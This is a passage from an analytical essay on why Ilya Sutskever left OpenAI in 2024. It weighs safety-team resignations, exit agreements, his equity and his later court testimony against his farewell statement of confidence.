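The case that Sutskever left over safety rests mostly on what other people did and said. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, quit within hours of the farewell statement. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the two words "I resigned" as Leike's entire announcement.

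Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X that Friday, 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that a long-running dispute with OpenAI's leaders over its priorities had reached "a breaking point" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). More specifically, he complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research (CNN, 2024). Altman replied on X, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

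Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, had already quit in April. He told Samuel of Vox that he had joined hoping OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Hetzner's article also lists William Saunders, who had left earlier in the year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. It includes a post by the writer Rutger Bregman calling the departures "an exodus of safety researchers". That exaggerates how similar the departures were, because they took place over several months and one person did not choose to go. But Leike and Kokotajlo gave very similar reasons on the record.

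OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team the same week and moved the remaining researchers into other groups. The company confirmed to WIRED that the team no longer existed. It had announced the team ten months earlier as a four-year effort.

Sutskever clearly cared about this work. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he testified at the trial that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term" and described its purpose as finding technical ways to keep "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe. He is therefore unlikely to have been indifferent to the treatment that Leike described.

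Still, Leike's reasons for leaving may not have been Sutskever's. Leike was writing about his own disagreements. OpenAI dissolved the team after both leaders had gone, so that cannot be why Sutskever left, unless he knew it was coming. He had also apparently been absent during the months when the team was "sailing against the wind". If Kahn's sources are right that the team got less computing power in his absence, the shortage was partly a result of his break with Altman. It may have driven Leike out without having much to do with Sutskever's decision.

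Leike wrote of disagreements that began before the winter, and Sutskever may have shared them. Early press reports of a quarrel over product releases also suggest that he did, but he later gave a different reason under oath.

### How the explanations fit together

These explanations can all be true. A new idea "felt more suitable for a new company" partly because of what the old company was like. By May 2024, Sutskever had lost his seat on OpenAI's board, someone else was running research, and the chief executive knew that Sutskever had voted to dismiss him. CTech presents SSI as the eventual result of the tension at OpenAI, although Sutskever did not make that connection in his answer.

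The new project and the concern about safety also overlap. SSI has safety in its name, and its founders promised at the launch to insulate its work from short-term commercial pressures. That is close to a remedy for what Leike had complained about a month earlier. (The founders of a new laboratory also have an obvious interest in presenting it as different from the market leader, so the promise is only modest evidence of what Sutskever thought was wrong with OpenAI.)

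He most likely stopped working in November because of the broken relationship and resigned in May because of the new project. Concern about safety probably influenced both decisions, since it was part of his complaint about Altman and shaped the company he went on to found. But there is less evidence that it was the deciding reason for him than for Leike or Kokotajlo, who both said it was theirs.

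The explanations conflict only in their extreme versions. One extreme version is that he would have left in May 2024 for his new project even if the board had never tried to remove Altman. Hardly anything supports this, given his six months away. The other is that he left because he thought OpenAI was on course to build something dangerous. This contradicts his farewell statement that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", so how likely it is depends largely on whether he meant that.

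### Reasons to take the statement literally

Sutskever could have thanked his colleagues, praised the research and left without making a forecast about AGI, and nobody would have noticed the omission. Instead he vouched for the outcome that mattered most to him professionally, and he tied it to particular people, including Altman. This was a substantial endorsement from a scientist who had made the control of superintelligence his main research subject.

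He has not publicly withdrawn the statement since. If he considered going back to OpenAI soon afterwards, as the Wall Street Journal reported, that also counts in favour of the statement, because few people would return to a laboratory they expected to cause a disaster. The reports do not mention him wanting to return to prevent one, though a worried researcher might.

Some of the statement was almost certainly sincere. He called OpenAI's trajectory "miraculous", and two years later he told the court that the difference between OpenAI's models of 2017 and those of 2024 was "like the difference between an ant and a cat", Piedmont Exedra reported. But he could admire the models' progress without being confident that the company would make them safe.

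His loyalty to OpenAI's purpose also seems to have lasted. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported his testimony that he had turned down a salary of $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and his remark that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", which bears on Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit form. But someone can believe in the mission without being confident that the current leaders will achieve it, and Sutskever is not reported to have repeated his statement of confidence in court.

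### Reasons to discount it

The most serious objection is that roughly half a year before he praised Altman's leadership, Sutskever had written in his memo that Altman lied consistently, and had wanted him dismissed. He might have changed his mind, but there is little sign of it in his testimony. His later doubts about second-hand information could have softened his view somewhat, but he named no new facts in Altman's favour.

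Sutskever wrote the memo for three directors and the farewell statement for the public, including OpenAI's staff, investors and competitors. People are usually franker in private, so the memo is the better guide to what he thought of Altman, at least in the autumn of 2023.

He had also made a conciliatory statement for the company's sake in November 2023, when he publicly regretted Altman's removal. At the trial he called his change of sides "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last attempt. If he could put OpenAI's survival ahead of a full account of his views then, he could have done the same in May 2024, when a warning from the departing chief scientist would have harmed the company.

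Senior people who leave a company tend to praise it, and "safe and beneficial" was a stock phrase at OpenAI. Carroll Wainwright, a researcher there, used it in a tribute to Leike that Hetzner quotes. Sutskever's statement is therefore less specific than it looks, since he was repeating the company's own description of its goal and adding that he was confident. But custom did not force him to be so generous. Leike, a leader of the same team, left the same week and was much harsher in his posts that Friday.

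#### The exit agreements

A contract may have limited what he could say. Samuel reported that week that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that people who refused stood to lose their equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back equity that anyone had earned, and that the provision on cancelling it should not have been in the company's documents. Days later OpenAI released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

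No public evidence shows whether Sutskever signed such an agreement. If he did, a non-disparagement clause could explain why he left out the memo and the November crisis, but not why he wrote that he was confident, since such a clause forbids criticism but does not require praise. The clause would matter more to the argument that he never withdrew the statement, because a person who is not allowed to criticise a company cannot easily say that he has lost confidence in it. A co-founder might well have negotiated an agreement with promises on both sides, which would have remained in force after the release.

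#### His stake in OpenAI

Sutskever also had money at risk. He confirmed in the deposition that he owned equity in OpenAI when he left and still did, but his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. Reuters reported that, according to figures given at the trial, it was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. He said its value had risen since he left, so it would have been worth less in May 2024, though probably still a very large sum. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees for the deposition, but he was not sure.

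The stake gave him a reason to avoid alarming investors, but it is harder to say whether he acted on it. He had once given up a very large salary to join OpenAI, and in 2026, when the stake was worth more than ever, he confirmed his charges against its chief executive in open court. However, he was testifying under oath and had much less choice about what to say than when he wrote a post on X.

### How much the statement can prove

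Sutskever's statement does little to show whether he was confident or had private doubts. He would naturally have written it if he was confident. If he had serious doubts about Altman but still hoped that OpenAI would succeed, he might well have written it too, out of courtesy, caution or a wish not to damage the company.

The statement is stronger evidence against the theory that he left in alarm, whether over a secret breakthrough or over OpenAI's general direction. In November 2023 he had been willing to risk his position, and perhaps the company, to remove its chief executive. If he had then become convinced that OpenAI was heading for catastrophe, he would have had to publish a reassurance he believed to be false about the danger he cared about most, when he could simply have left that sentence out. The alarm theory is still possible, but its supporters need evidence that outweighs his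 own words, and they have not produced any.

The statement is very weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would succeed "under the leadership of" Altman and others, and he could have written that while thinking Altman was a capable leader who often lied.

### His later testimony on safety and power

At the trial, Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", safe AGI included, connecting it to safety more openly than he had in the deposition. Piedmont Exedra reports that the memo itself accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". If those words were in the memo, Sutskever had linked Altman to a safety risk in writing before he publicly declared his confidence, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. If he used them only in court, he may have been agreeing with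 a lawyer's wording or stating a view he formed later. The opening charge that he confirmed in the deposition did not mention safety.

In either case he was describing Altman's behaviour before the removal, not his own reasons for resigning. The verdict does not help settle whether he was right about Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason, without a ruling on their merits.

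A remark from the deposition suggests how he might have held both opinions at once. He told OpenAI's lawyer that, with very few exceptions, the person who ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that the choice will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for someone "who would be described as a saint" to reach that position, and added, "I think it's worth trying."

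Someone who expects every likely leader to resemble a politician could distrust Altman and still rate OpenAI's chances as highly as any rival's. He could also start his own company to try to do better. But Sutskever did not mention Altman or SSI in that answer. He began it with "Right now", so he was giving his opinion as of October 2025, and he may not have held it when he wrote the farewell statement.
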